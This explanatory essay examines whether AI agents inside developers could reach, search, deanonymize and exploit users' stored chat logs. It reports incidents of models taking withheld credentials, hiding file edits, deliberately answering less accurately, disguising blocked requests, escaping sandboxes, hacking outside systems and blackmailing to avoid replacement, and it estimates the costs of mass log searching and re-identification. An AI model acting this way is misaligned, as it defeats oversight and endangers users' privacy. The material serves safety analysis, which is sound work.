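Suppose a chart shows daily conversations in a developer's app falling by 20% on a Tuesday, and an agent has to find out why. This is an ordinary task for such an agent. Xu and colleagues, for example, show theirs explaining a December dip in the use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other apps. A logging fault that began on November 13, 2025, had made the system undercount that use.

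In the pass-through version, a product manager asks the question. The agent queries the table behind the chart, splits the counts by country and app version, and finds that only users of the newest Android version of the app are missing. It then opens the table of events that feeds the chart, which has one row per conversation with an account number and a time. The new version sends its events under a different name, so the chart has stopped counting them. The agent has seen totals and some metadata about individual accounts. It couldn't have opened the messages, because the product manager can't. If the abuse investigator had asked the same question, the agent could have read the messages, although it didn't need them to answer.

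Suppose the agent has a service account, and an automatic alert starts it at night. It checks the scheduled jobs, the error logs and the event stream. To find out whether conversations are missing or just uncounted, it compares the number of events with the number of rows in the main conversation store. This comparison requires only a row count, but if engineers gave the account ordinary read permission for the whole table, the agent can also read the messages. It can read them on any other night too, whatever it is investigating. The engineers could have limited its access to the row count, but somebody would have had to anticipate that it needed nothing more.

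In the pipeline version, an agent reads each conversation before it is counted in the chart and discards the ones that bots wrote. To explain the drop, it compares Monday's discarded conversations with Tuesday's. It finds that after an update it began to discard conversations from real people who had pasted in long documents. The agent has to read private text to do this job, and taking away its database permissions would not prevent that. The developer can still control how much text the agent receives at once, whether names come with it, and whether the agent can send out anything beyond a verdict of "bot" or "person".

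### One session and thousands

Pass-through access limits what a single session can read, so the product manager's agent can't see more than she can. But together, the sessions can reach any table that at least one employee who uses an agent can read. Nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees use Codex, according to company figures reported by The Next Web, so if 50 people can read a store of conversations, about 49 of them probably use Codex. The upper limit on the agents' combined reach is therefore close to everything that at least one employee can read. Their actual reach may be smaller, because not every Codex session connects to the data warehouse.

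A human workforce also has this combined access, but copies of one model may share a disposition that a human workforce doesn't. Even so, the combined access matters only if the sessions can pool what they read, or if one session can do harm with what it reads on its own. Separate sessions don't ordinarily know what the others have seen, so they would need a shared place to leave information, such as a document, a Slack channel or a code repository.

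The memory layer of OpenAI's data agent is one possible channel for smuggling secrets, since a memory saved in one employee's session can apply to the whole company. These memories are supposed to hold things like the correct filter for an experiment. The agent asks the user before it saves one, and OpenMetadata says permission checks apply at every layer. The memory layer would probably be a poor channel, but a busy employee might well approve a note she hasn't read closely.

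The number of sessions is also growing faster than people's ability to watch them. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using the equivalent of 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of a human researcher, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. A rising share of the staff ran four or more sessions at once. A researcher who does this gives her access rights to every one of those sessions but can follow perhaps one closely. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, agents directed by Anthropic employees were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. The agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person, so the hours overstate how much they did.

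### What outside reviewers found

As recently as April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that there was no public evidence about the tools and resources AI agents had inside their developers. They therefore grouped what such agents could conceivably do into access (reading information and using resources such as computing power), write (creating new code and tools) and execute (putting code or machines to work). In one of their hypothetical cases, a system could see a company's safety and oversight mechanisms because it reviewed the company's code.

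OpenAI told VentureBeat that Codex reviews every proposed code change before the company merges it. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents can access some company systems and inspect the documentation and code behind safeguards. An agent with this access could learn which conversation stores exist and how the company protects them, even without permission to read any conversations.

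Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, their most capable internal models and private information for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR found that internal agents often have permissions comparable to those of human employees, and it knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of the agents' actions, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. This is the best public evidence on the question, but it doesn't show which employees have comparable permissions. Most staff at an AI developer probably can't browse users' chats, so an agent with an average employee's permissions couldn't either.

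METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR was also not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial tests. These findings are less reassuring about conversation logs than about a takeover of the developer's computers, because an agent could read a few valuable chats during an authorized task without running for long or on many machines.

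The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a potential way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. This implies that OpenAI meant Codex to have less access than the employee using it. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, describes such limits, including rules on which systems agents can use and when a person must approve an action.

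An agent that used the flaw would still have been limited by the permissions on the employee's own account. The recruiter's agent might have gained little from it, but the agent of an engineer who administers a logging store could have gained access to the whole store. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The groups had not verified the fixes, and they published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information.

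## The access internal agents have gained beyond their tasks

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several cases in which their own agents gained access beyond their permissions. Some picked up credentials nobody had given them, some got around blocks, and some broke into other organizations' systems. None of these agents is known to have read users' stored conversations. But an agent that can get past one limit may be able to get past the limits protecting those conversations, so it matters what the agents were doing, why they did it and how anyone noticed.

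### Tokens that Claude Opus 4.6 collected

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens", a type of credential, by Claude Opus 4.6 when staff tried it out before its release. In a few other cases, the model sent unauthorized emails to finish a task.

The finding comes from Anthropic's pre-release alignment assessment, which drew partly on monitoring of the internal trial. The summary in the February report leaves out the tasks, the number of tokens and the systems the tokens opened, and it doesn't mention users' conversations. Anthropic thinks the behavior is "well explained by the simple goal of completing assigned tasks". It knew of no case in which the model had actively tried to hide its actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning. Better instructions somewhat reduced the model's excess initiative in coding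 work, and Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, accordingly. Instructions didn't help when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

An agent that takes a token for one task can keep the access it gives after the task ends. Suppose an agent has to fix a failing test that depends on a table it can't read. It finds an engineer's token in a settings file and uses it, and the test passes. The agent was only trying to make the test pass, but until somebody revokes the token, it can open whatever the engineer can, including stored conversations if she administers them.

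### Withheld credentials and hidden edits

Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, caused more serious trouble. Before Anthropic began using an early version internally on February 24, 2026, it held a 24-hour review, its first such review of a model, to check that it wouldn't damage internal systems. The early version passed, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an April report on the model's testing, lists a series of incidents from testing and internal use.

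In several of these cases, an early version of the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, by inspecting other programs running on the same computer. They included credentials for messaging services, for source control (the system that stores a company's code and its history) and for the Anthropic API. In one case, the model interfered with a running program to try to change the outside address that the program sent data to. Occasionally, the model kept going after the surrounding software had explicitly warned it not to work around an obstacle.

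Anthropic doesn't mention user conversations in any of these incidents, and the credentials probably wouldn't have given direct access to them. A messaging credential might expose employees' messages to each other. An API credential lets a program send requests to Claude, but ordinarily not read other customers' past requests. Access to source control could be a more useful first step, because code shows where data is stored and sometimes contains passwords. The attempt to redirect a program's data is the closest of these incidents to a leak, though Anthropic doesn't say what the program was sending.

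Early versions also sometimes hid what they had done. Anthropic puts the rate during internal testing at less than one interaction in 100,000 and gives three examples. In one, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the edits wouldn't appear in the change history. In another, it came across the exact answer to an estimation question through a prohibited method. It then worked out its own answer and reasoned that its submission shouldn't be too accurate. In the third, a safety feature blocked it from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate but disguised the request and tried again, and the feature blocked it again.

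Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes as it works) during these episodes. They found patterns they associate with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. For protecting stored data, the hidden file edits are the most worrying example, because the model could alter the change history. An audit log, which records who read or changed data and when, has to be kept where the agent can't alter it.

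Automated monitoring, which reviews agent sessions afterward, found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version of the model. Anthropic cautions that the rate may be higher in other kinds of work, such as work with more opportunity to cover something up.

A simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from an isolated test computer and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher learned this from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. It didn't reach any of Anthropic's internal systems in that test. On another occasion, the model published an employee's internal code on a public page against the employee's wishes. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped all the similar evaluations that anyone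 was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. It admits that it didn't know how much risk the early versions posed when it first used them. It had struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers in its automated tests, and this behavior occurs in those sessions. All the severe incidents involved early versions. Anthropic hasn't seen the final version misbehave as badly, though that version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

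Training is a likely source of the habit. If a model can complete a training task by getting around an obstacle, and the task's designers haven't noticed, it earns a reward for doing so and becomes more likely to do it again. Anthropic checks training tasks for such flaws, but acknowledges in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as the system card, that these checks didn't catch every flawed task in time. Its monitoring had also detected the model expanding its own access when it was blocked during training.

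Anthropic points out that Mythos Preview has no permission to manage access controls, so it can't grant itself access to a database. This restriction is sensible, but a credential taken from another program could make it irrelevant. Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It doesn't consider them a significant safety risk at this capability level, but says the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

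### Unwatched agents on a sensitive cluster

Section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes the unlogged employee's agent whose sub-agent deleted jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to rud.is, old instructions made the agent start its sub-agents with permission checks off.

Permission checks make a coding agent stop and ask before taking an action. Switching them off doesn't give the agent new passwords or rights to read data. The sub-agents presumably had whatever access the employee's session had, and nothing made them pause before using it, so this case involves unsupervised use of existing access more than an agent gaining new access.

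Anthropic found out from the deleted jobs. If a sub-agent had copied a table of conversations instead, no jobs would have disappeared, and no monitoring record would have shown the copying. Neither rud.is nor *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long critical review of the August document by the blogger thezvi, identifies the sensitive resources. One guess is that they were unreleased models or their training data, which such a cluster would plausibly hold. It is therefore unknown whether the agents could have reached any user conversations.

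Anthropic's explanation that the sub-agent mistook other people's jobs for its own is plausible, since deleting them is a poor way to pursue a secret plan. But without a monitoring record, the case provides much less evidence about motive than the Mythos Preview incidents, where researchers could examine what the model had written and computed.

Anthropic says controls it has since added would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the checks. At the time of the August report, its monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive clusters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a later update, reports that monitoring now covers most internal use of its frontier models as agents. The company is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

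### Break-ins at other organizations

The largest known incident began inside OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of its models' hacking skills. The agents escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment), reached the open internet without human direction and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Cyera, identifies the models as the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype used only inside OpenAI.

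Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the program scoring their test worked.

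Conversations with ChatGPT don't seem to have played any part in this. But the message board shows that agents can find a place to pool information even when their developer means to keep them apart.

Events at OpenAI led Anthropic to scan roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests, and it found three incidents in which its models had gained access to real systems. Anthropic says the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that the earliest incident dated from April. None of the models deliberately tried to escape its test environment. The tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so the models probably had no access to users' chats.

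SecurityWeek reports that the search missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. That batch contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organization's system in January. The break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic had the transcript.

Anthropic calls its models' actions in these incidents misaligned but narrow in scope. The models were always trying to solve the exercises they had been given, though in some cases they tried to stop the task. No copy of Claude tried to coordinate with another agent. A mistaken belief that the targets were part of a simulation can't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged that real-world harm was more likely and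 still took offensive actions.

According to rud.is, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one challenge 122 times in late July with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 of the runs, or about 8%, a model took unsanctioned action against real targets. There were 19 such actions in total, and Mythos 5, running without its normal safeguards, took 17 of them. The 8% rate can't be applied to agents working on a developer's data, because they wouldn't normally have instructions to hack anything.

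### Overeager or misaligned

Whether an overeager agent counts as misaligned depends on the definition. Under the strict definition, which is based on an agent's aims, taking a token to finish an assigned job is a marginal case. Anthropic's August report uses a broader definition, which thezvi quotes. It counts a particular computation inside the model as misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would have to find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. Taking a withheld credential could easily meet both conditions without any hidden goal, so Anthropic can call an action misaligned without claiming that the model had one.

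If the agents were only overeager, the people whose conversations a developer stores face less risk. An overeager agent exceeds its limits when they get in the way of its task, and messages about a user's divorce would help with very few tasks. Such an agent would have no reason to search for blackmail material or save it for later. The problem should also be easier to fix, because a developer can give the agent the permission it needs, make refusals clearer, or stop rewarding workarounds in training.

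Some evidence suggests that hidden goals don't arise easily. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models for research and reports that most were bad at being misaligned. One misbehaved only in some settings, and models trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted lying when pressed. In another study, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and needed intensive additional training to stop it from confessing. If coherent deception is this hard to produce on purpose, it seems unlikely to appear by accident. But most of these experiments used models much weaker than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says this significantly limits its confidence that the results apply to the newer model.

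Overeagerness also explains most of the individual cases well. It explains the escape from the test computer less well, because posting the method on public websites did nothing to complete the task. Anthropic interprets the posting as an unrequested effort to demonstrate success, which seems reasonable. But if overeagerness can cover actions a task doesn't require as well as those it does, the explanation becomes harder to disprove. An agent that took access its task had no use for, kept it and hid it would be stronger evidence of another motive. No published case clearly fits that description.

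The main counterargument is that a token gives access to the same tables whether an agent took it to pass a test or to look for secrets. The incidents show that models can find credentials, get around blocks and conceal changes, so an agent with a worse aim wouldn't have to develop these skills from scratch. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks during normal work without attracting attention. The testers had explicitly told it to do this, so the test doesn't show whether it would do so unprompted.

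In simulations, models sometimes act on motives other than finishing the assigned task. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe experiments in which agents covertly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. These simulations are weak evidence about ordinary work, but they make it harder to argue that only the aim of finishing a task could lead a model to misuse its access.

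The known incidents are also a biased sample, since deleted jobs and break-ins attract more attention than an agent quietly reading data. Anthropic argues that a model consistently pursuing a harmful goal would probably have shown warning signs by now. It accepts that a model could in principle decide it must not be caught and act only in ways that would go unnoticed for months, but considers this very unlikely in models up to the level of Opus 4.6. thezvi is less convinced and points out that Anthropic didn't notice the unintended internet access in its own tests until it went back to look.

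Judgments about motive depend partly on what a model writes while it reasons, and this evidence has become less reliable. According to the August report, Anthropic accidentally let the written reasoning influence rewards in 5.1% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that earns a better score, whether or not it reflects what the model is doing. thezvi reports that Anthropic believes the mistake substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, although it found no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. The examination of internal activity doesn't depend on the written text in the same way, but it revealed signs of concealment, so it doesn't support only the innocent explanation.

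On the published evidence, overeagerness is the best explanation for most of these cases. That should make it seem less likely that today's agents are searching conversations for secrets, but it should do much less to reduce the estimated chance that an agent could reach the conversations if it tried. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents in hacking tests, according to The Next Web, though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low".

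An agent could also gain access to private conversations through overeagerness alone. For example, an agent asked to explain a drop in a usage chart might need to count the rows in a table of conversations. If it lacks permission to query the table, it might use an abuse investigator's token to get the count. It would then have a credential that also opens the full text of the messages. If the same model has a harmful disposition that only certain material brings out, the agent may first encounter that material when it already has this access.

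More capable models may make this more likely even if they behave better on average. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to that point but thinks it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, whose clients may face more danger than a novice's because the guide takes them on harder climbs. Similarly, people give a reliable agent broader access and check on it less often.

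The natural response to visible overreach is to train it away, and the final version of Mythos Preview suggests that this can work. But if the developer penalizes credential theft only when it notices the theft, the model can learn either to leave credentials alone or to take them without being noticed. Anthropic evidently takes this possibility seriously. When it added a classifier to watch for bad behavior during training, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. A fall in reported incidents after such training would be encouraging, but it could mean either that the model had stopped taking credentials or that it had learned to hide the thefts.

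## Finding useful facts in millions of conversations

Nearly all the text in a store of conversations is useless to an agent that can open it. To learn anything it can act on, the agent has to find the few valuable records, work out whom each one describes and check that the information is true. Language models have made searching text very easy and identifying people much easier than it used to be. Checking facts is still hard, because the evidence is usually outside the logs.

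### The cost of reading everything

Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The cost of reading a set of conversations is the total number of tokens times the price per token. Suppose 20 million conversations average 2,000 tokens each, and a small model can read a million tokens for $0.10. Reading all 40 billion tokens would cost $4,000. A person who spent one minute on each conversation would need more than 160 years of full-time work.

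The 20 million figure is the size of the New York Times sample. The conversation length and the price are assumptions, and the length may be too high. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 170,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with OpenAI's models. In the median conversation, the user typed only 45 words, or about 60 tokens. If every conversation were that short, an agent could read only the users' messages in all 20 million for about $120. The real cost would be higher because some people paste in long documents, which an agent would have good reason to read.

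OpenAI's full store is much larger than the sample. The magistrate judge in the case referred to "tens of billions" of records, according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. Reading 20 billion conversations at the assumed length and price would cost $4 million. An internal agent wouldn't have to pay, but it would need the developer's computers. If one copy of the small model reads 10,000 tokens a second, a thousand copies could read the sample in a little over an hour and the 20 billion conversations in 46 days. That much unexplained computing would be easy to notice, and the databases would ordinarily also record the reads.

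However, bulk reading is sometimes an agent's assigned job, as when Anthropic had a model check its contractor transcripts. A misaligned agent with such an assignment could pick out valuable messages as it read, with almost no extra work. An agent that already has a particular person in mind doesn't need to read everything. It can search for a name, or use the developer's existing topic labels and search indexes.

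### Why most hits are false

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains something the agent wants, or 2,000 in the sample. That is about as rare as OpenAI said relevant chats were in the New York Times case. A filter that catches 90% of the valuable conversations finds 1,800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the others, it returns about 200,000 false hits. Fewer than one hit in a hundred is real, despite the low error rate, because worthless conversations far outnumber valuable ones.

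A second reading is cheap because the first discards 99% of the text. The flagged conversations contain about 400 million tokens. A better model that costs $10 per million tokens, a hundred times as much as the small one, could read them for another $4,000. If it again catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, it leaves 1,620 real conversations and about 2,000 false ones, so about 45% are real. In practice the result would probably be worse, because the two models would make some of the same mistakes, and both could accept a realistic short story about a secret merger.

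The problem is much smaller when the agent wants something common. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete histories. A model classified 1.24 million of their messages and found personal information in 34.5%. It labeled about 8,000 messages, or roughly one in 155, as containing account credentials. If valuable conversations were that common, about 37% of those the same filter flagged after a single reading would be valuable. Some of the credentials have surely expired, and the model probably mislabeled some messages, but an agent would still find passwords far more easily than information about mergers.

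An agent can also accept only the hits it is most confident about, even if it then misses most of the valuable conversations. A lawyer searching for evidence may need every relevant document, but a blackmailer may need only one good secret. If a stricter filter caught 5% of the valuable conversations in the sample, it would still find 100.

### Putting names to conversations

A saved chat normally belongs to an account with a name or email address attached, so an agent that can read both the chat and the account details doesn't have to work out who wrote it. It may still have to work out whom the chat is about, for example when a lawyer describes a client without naming him. De-identified copies also omit the writer's name.

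Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that language models could infer a lot about people from ordinary writing. They labeled 520 Reddit profiles by hand with attributes such as age, location, occupation and income, then gave the comments to GPT-4. Its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time. In one of their illustrations, a commuter complains of waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 links the phrase to a driving maneuver associated with Melbourne. When the researchers used a commercial tool to remove places, ages and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool deleted plain statements but left most of the subtle clues. GPT-4's overall accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the attributes that human labelers found easiest, but by only 8 for the hardest.

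The donated ChatGPT histories gave more mixed results. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then asked Llama 3.3, a freely available model, to infer three attributes of 1,057 users. They scored it with F1, which combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. But it misidentified half of the women as men, often because they wrote about technical subjects, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right bracket. An agent relying on such guesses would make predictable mistakes about particular people.

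A country and an age bracket aren't enough to identify someone. The strongest evidence that models can identify the actual person comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), which studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to name most of the rest. This cost $1 to $4 per profile. At that price, trying to name the subjects of all 3,620 conversations left after the second reading would cost about $3,600 to $14,500, though one conversation usually contains far fewer clues than a person's whole posting history.

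Lermen and colleagues also built a method for matching people against a large list. It summarizes each person's writing and finds the 100 candidates whose summaries are closest in meaning. One model picks the best match and a stronger model checks it. The method found 45.1% of the correct matches among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts when the researchers set it strictly enough that 99% of its answers were right. An older method found 0.1%.

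In these tests, every person had a match to find. The researchers also used Reddit histories that they had split in two to estimate what would happen if only one profile in 10,000 had a match. They concluded that a strict enough setting would still find about 9% of the matches, with 90% of its answers right. The 9% figure is an extrapolation, because it requires no more than about one false alarm per million unmatched profiles, and they tested only 5,000. Even with no false alarms among those 5,000, the true rate could be hundreds of times higher than one in a million.

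The people in such tests are also unusually easy to find. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that users who link their forum accounts to their real names may care less about anonymity than most. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. The best models, with web search, named 47% to 48% of the people. For six of the stronger models, 18% to 45% of all answers were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the answers they gave with high confidence. An agent could therefore discard most of its wrong guesses without outside help. But on 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released in redacted form, Wen and Li could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. The true number could be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the correct identities.

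The test closest to a developer's logs found even fewer matches. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) started with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions and used a model to select 30 that seemed relevant to privacy. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave the 30 conversations together to an agent with web access. The agent identified one person by combining an approximate location, a research topic, clues about publications and the timing of career events. The researchers could confirm the answer because the logs came from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users. The rate per person, one in 12, is more relevant than the rate per session, one in 1,916, to an agent that can read everything an individual has written.

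### Logs stripped of names

These results suggest that removing names protects most people who write short, ordinary messages, but works poorly for people who write at length about unusual work and have a public record that an agent can compare with their messages. Scientists, executives and public officials are likely to fit that description, and their secrets would probably be worth more to an agent than the average user's.

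Better masking gives limited protection. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews that models had already identified correctly, and at least one model could still name the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details also make the text less useful for research.

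An internal agent may have an advantage over these outside researchers because its developer holds both de-identified copies of chats and named accounts. If the original chat is still in the user's account, the agent may only have to search for a distinctive sentence from the de-identified copy. If the user has deleted the original, the agent can compare the copy with the user's other chats. Pham and colleagues tested this kind of matching, assuming that the AI provider itself was the attacker. They treated the latest quarter of each dataset as anonymous and compared those conversations with earlier ones from known users.

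They set their method to wrongly match no more than 10% of users who had no earlier history. At that setting, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of known users of AI coding tools, but at most about 10% of known WildChat users. The coding test included only about 30 known users, and older histories generally worked less well. Tools that rewrote users' messages to disguise their style barely reduced the success rate. In a store with millions of users, a 10% false-match rate would still give an agent many wrong names unless it had other evidence.

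Models can also identify people while doing unrelated work. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked for an ordinary business analysis. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of clue, and GPT-5 in at most 25%. An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude's average from 77% to 7%, but a misaligned agent might identify the person without saying so. When Wen and Li tested similar instructions, the model had already found the name in a web search in 37% of the responses that withheld it.

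Developers therefore shouldn't treat a de-identified store as safe for any agent to read. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how people's requests develop over a conversation, argues that protection requires limiting access and keeping less data, as well as redaction. That seems right, though removing names still helps because it makes identification slower and less certain.

### Whether what users wrote is true

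Even a conversation linked to the right person may contain false information. A user might claim to be a doctor to get a franker answer about drug doses. A novelist might write as a man hiding money from his wife, and a son might describe his mother's symptoms as his own to save typing. People also leave out context they already know, so a question about breaking a contract could concern a real dispute or a law school exercise. When Zaman and Garimella examined 200 messages their model had flagged as personal, they noted that first-person statements in riddles aren't disclosures and that a description of fear doesn't establish a diagnosis. There seems to be little research on how often users mislead assistants or write on someone else's behalf.

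On the other hand, most people want useful help, which gives them a reason to be accurate. An engineer who wants working code pastes in the real error message, and someone preparing a tax return has to give her real income. Users are probably more reliable when they give details a task requires than when they mention themselves in passing, but this is a guess. People also disclose a lot even when they don't have to identify themselves. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, whose users didn't need an account.

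Facts also go out of date. By the end of 2026, the newest chats in the New York Times sample will be two years old, so an agent seeking current facts would have to keep reading new conversations. Reading 60 billion conversations a year would cost about $33,000 a day at the assumed length and price, and each day's reading would give someone another chance to notice.

Rereading a message, even with a better model, can show whether it is consistent but not whether it is true. The agent can test a password only by trying it, which creates a login record at another company and may alert the owner. It can confirm a merger before the announcement only by finding someone who knows. Public records help only when the person or event has left some. Even confirming a name, which is often easier than confirming an affair, can fail. Ko and colleagues also tried their method on 40 search histories from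 an old AOL data release, choosing ones that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and could confirm who had written only 10 of them.

An agent can sometimes check a claim against other conversations in the store. Personal disclosures continued throughout the donated histories, with only about 52% in the first half, so an agent could see whether a user mentioned the same employer or illness months later. A consistent lie would pass that test, so agreement between users who don't know each other is better evidence, and an agent can look for it without contacting anyone.

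## What private conversations would let an agent do

After an agent has found a useful conversation, identified the person it describes and confirmed that the details are true, it still has to use that knowledge to get something it wants, such as continued access to the company's systems or less supervision. It could threaten the person, try to persuade her, use a password she pasted into the chat or act on a plan she disclosed. If she works for the developer, the agent might also learn from her chats how the developer monitors its agents. Researchers have tested threats and persuasion in experiments, but apparently not with people's real chat histories.

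### Coercion

In June 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic study in which language models blackmailed a fictional executive. Each model ran an email account at an invented company, and in the main version its instructions gave it the goal of promoting American industry. The model read emails showing that the executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had a different goal, and others showing that he was having an affair. It could send messages, and nobody had told it to threaten him.

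Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some of the 16 models used it much less often. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the original scenario, and in an adapted version it used blackmail in 9% of runs. Telling the models not to use personal affairs as leverage made blackmail much less common but didn't eliminate it.

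Critics called the scenario contrived, and the researchers accepted much of that criticism. They had deliberately left the models little choice but to fail or do harm. They had also put the affair and the replacement close together in a small set of emails, which may have hinted that the two were connected. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on scheming AI with early attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls.

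Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote down whether it thought the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This makes the blackmail harder to dismiss as play-acting, because a model that was merely going along with an obvious test would presumably have shown the opposite pattern.

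For stored conversations, the bigger limitation is that the experiment skipped most of the steps of a real attempt. The model already had the secret, the man's name and his email address, and he happened to control its future. The study shows that models could recognize a secret as leverage and write a credible threat without being asked, but not that they could find such a secret among millions of chats. The 96% rate also can't be used to estimate how often an agent would try this in ordinary work.

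Anthropic believes that Claude models learned the blackmail behavior in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of existing text, and that later training didn't suppress it enough. On this account, blackmail is more like a habit that certain situations trigger than part of a long-term plan. Anthropic therefore considers such habits less dangerous, and expects them to coincide only rarely with a good opportunity to do harm. But an agent that sorts stored conversations would constantly read about affairs, threats and dismissals. It would encounter many more strange situations than a set of tests contains, and the text that triggered the habit would also contain the material for blackmail.

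Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a blackmail rate of zero on the original test. However, newer models are also better at recognizing tests. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) noted warning signs of this in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and expected that models might fairly soon be able to deliberately subvert many of its alignment assessments. In the later simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, agents covertly changed code and mislabeled transcripts, which suggests that training away one harmful behavior doesn't necessarily remove related ones.

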